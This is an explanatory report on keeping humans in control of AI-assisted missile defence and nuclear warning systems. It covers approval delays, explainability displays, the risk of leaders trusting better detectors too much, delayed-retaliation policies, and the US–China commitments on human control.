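With a 30-second human check, the defence would need about 1.8 times as many satellites to cover the same area as it would with no check. A ten-second check would require about 19 per cent more satellites than no check. Against a warhead that coasts through space for 20 minutes, a 30-second check would take only 2.5 per cent of the flight, and one person could approve a plan covering many shots.

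Human approval of interceptor launches usually prevents little more than a wasted shot. The boost phase may be an exception, because a mistaken shot could destroy another country's space rocket, possibly with a crew on board. Congress responded to this risk in the 1980s with a law, quoted by Hawley, that barred federal agencies from developing a boost-phase defence that could fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Time is also shortest in the boost phase, so waiting for approval hampers the defence most in the phase where a mistake could do the most harm.

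Commanders can avoid some of the delay from human checks by making decisions earlier. During a crisis, they could authorise automatic fire for the next hour at missiles rising from certain areas, and require approval everywhere else. General Guetlein's plan to automate more as a threat accelerates would need something like this. The people in charge would have to know exactly what each setting permits, and those in charge of the Patriot launchers did not.

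A nuclear launch is different because the delay does much less harm. Thirty seconds is a small part of the half hour before impact, and no attack requires the president to make hundreds of separate decisions within a minute.

### Whether it helps to see the machine's reasons

An explanation is most useful if it lets operators check the evidence for themselves. Kahn and colleagues note that the most effective designs in earlier research encouraged people to question and verify the output. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust.

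A display might report an attack with 97 per cent confidence because the plume resembles that of a known missile. The operator can do little with that except believe it or not. If the display also shows the infrared image and that a working radar has detected nothing, the operator has something to investigate. Falcone and colleagues imagine a warning centre where modernisation has hidden the raw data that a sergeant used to check alarms against. The sergeant has less than two minutes to report.

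Language models can write fluent explanations, but these may not describe how the system reached its decision. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* warns that an explanation written afterwards by a second model would be plausible rather than true. It proposes that systems record three things as they act: what they observed and how confident they were, which options they considered and how they scored them, and which version of the model was running. Keeping these records would not slow the system down much. Investigators could use them to distinguish a bad decision from a good decision based on bad data, though this would help more to prevent later mistakes than to stop one already under way.

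Engineers can measure whether an explanation helps. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators, records their decisions before and after they use the AI's explanations. It counts how often they rightly accept the AI's advice separately from how often they rightly keep their own answer. A warning centre could run the same test and reject any display that made officers abandon correct judgements more often.

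### How safety gains can be spent

A more accurate detector may do little good if leaders become readier to act on its alarms, as the earlier arithmetic on false alarms showed. It could even leave a country in more danger than before. Suppose a country has 0.5 false alarms a year, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear launch. The yearly risk is 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.05 per cent. Engineers then make false alarms ten times rarer. The table shows how the result depends on what leaders do next:

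| System | False alarms a year | Chance that each leads to launch | Yearly risk | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| New, leaders behave as before | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| New, leaders trust it more | 0.05 | 1% | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| New, leaders trust it much more | 0.05 | 2% | 0.1% | 4.9% |

In the last row, the better detector doubles the risk. This would happen only if leaders became more than ten times as likely to launch on a false alarm.

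The experiments suggest a smaller effect. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. If leaders' trust rose in the same proportion, to slightly less than double, the new system would still cut the yearly risk by about four-fifths. Results from cadets identifying aircraft are a poor guide to how presidents would behave, but they are some evidence against assuming that trust always cancels out the benefit.

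Organisations can change their behaviour much more than individuals do. A government that trusted its warning system might shorten the time for assessing an alarm, stop requiring a second sensor, or take greater risks in a crisis. The Army made this kind of change when it cut Patriot training after 1991. Falcone and colleagues argue that merely having the option to launch under attack encourages leaders to trust warnings too much, because the option is useful only if they act quickly.

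Governments may also remove people from nuclear decisions in order to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, accompanied by different kinds of nuclear threat. They found some, but not consistent, evidence that threats backed by an automated launch system were more believable or more effective. A government could therefore reduce human control even if it knew this made an accident more likely.

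### Using the extra time to wait

Leaders could instead use the extra time to be more careful. If AI identified a launch two minutes sooner, the president could spend those minutes waiting for radar data. This is more likely if the government has decided on this policy before the crisis, since a frightened president may not choose to wait.

Falcone and colleagues favour "decide under attack", a policy proposed by Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. The president could respond to a warning by ordering retaliation that would begin only after a delay. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If it was real, the forces would carry it out even if the president had died or lost contact with them. That should reduce the pressure to launch at once.

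In the last row of the table, leaders launch after 2 per cent of false alarms. If they gave delayed orders instead and cancelled 95 per cent of those orders in time, the yearly risk would fall from 0.1 per cent to 0.005 per cent. The new detector would then give its full tenfold improvement over the old system.

A serious weakness of the policy is that once the president has given a delayed order, the strike goes ahead unless someone cancels it. If an enemy or a fault caused a false alarm and then cut communications, the cancellation might not arrive. Falcone and his co-authors acknowledge this danger but think the delay and the alternative ways of sending a message would make it unlikely.

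The stricter policy of waiting for nuclear explosions before ordering any retaliation works only if weapons and someone with the authority to order their use survive. Ensuring that the weapons survive may be easier. Falcone and his co-authors cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American land-based missiles survived a first strike.

A government could also help with a smaller rule that keeps the present time limit for assessing an alarm even after software makes the assessment faster, so that officers gain the time saved.

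### What governments have promised

By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments had both endorsed human control, but their commitments left much open. In December 2024 Congress declared a policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Editorial Notes*. This protects the steps after the president decides but does not mention the warning that the president relies on. A president could still order a strike, and people could carry it out, because an AI had misread a satellite image.

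For weapons in general, a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to The Space Review. Hawley's experience shows that such wording can mean little. Air defences had long been required to have "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and developers claimed to meet the requirement by having someone at the console.

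The United States and China made a narrower but firmer commitment in November 2024. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru, the White House said that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

President Trump and Xi apparently went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control",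 according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Bessent's description leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". Firing an interceptor at an incoming missile is a military decision but may not be a major action, so the first wording would rule out the autonomous defence that Porter wants, while the second might allow it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would check.

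American domestic policy is also unsettled. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in military AI, but Congress has passed neither.

A human could be "involved" by approving each strike, by watching a system and being able to stop it, or by having switched it on earlier that day. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations without clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans. A useful written agreement would therefore have to specify which decisions it covers and how much time and independent evidence the person must have before making them.
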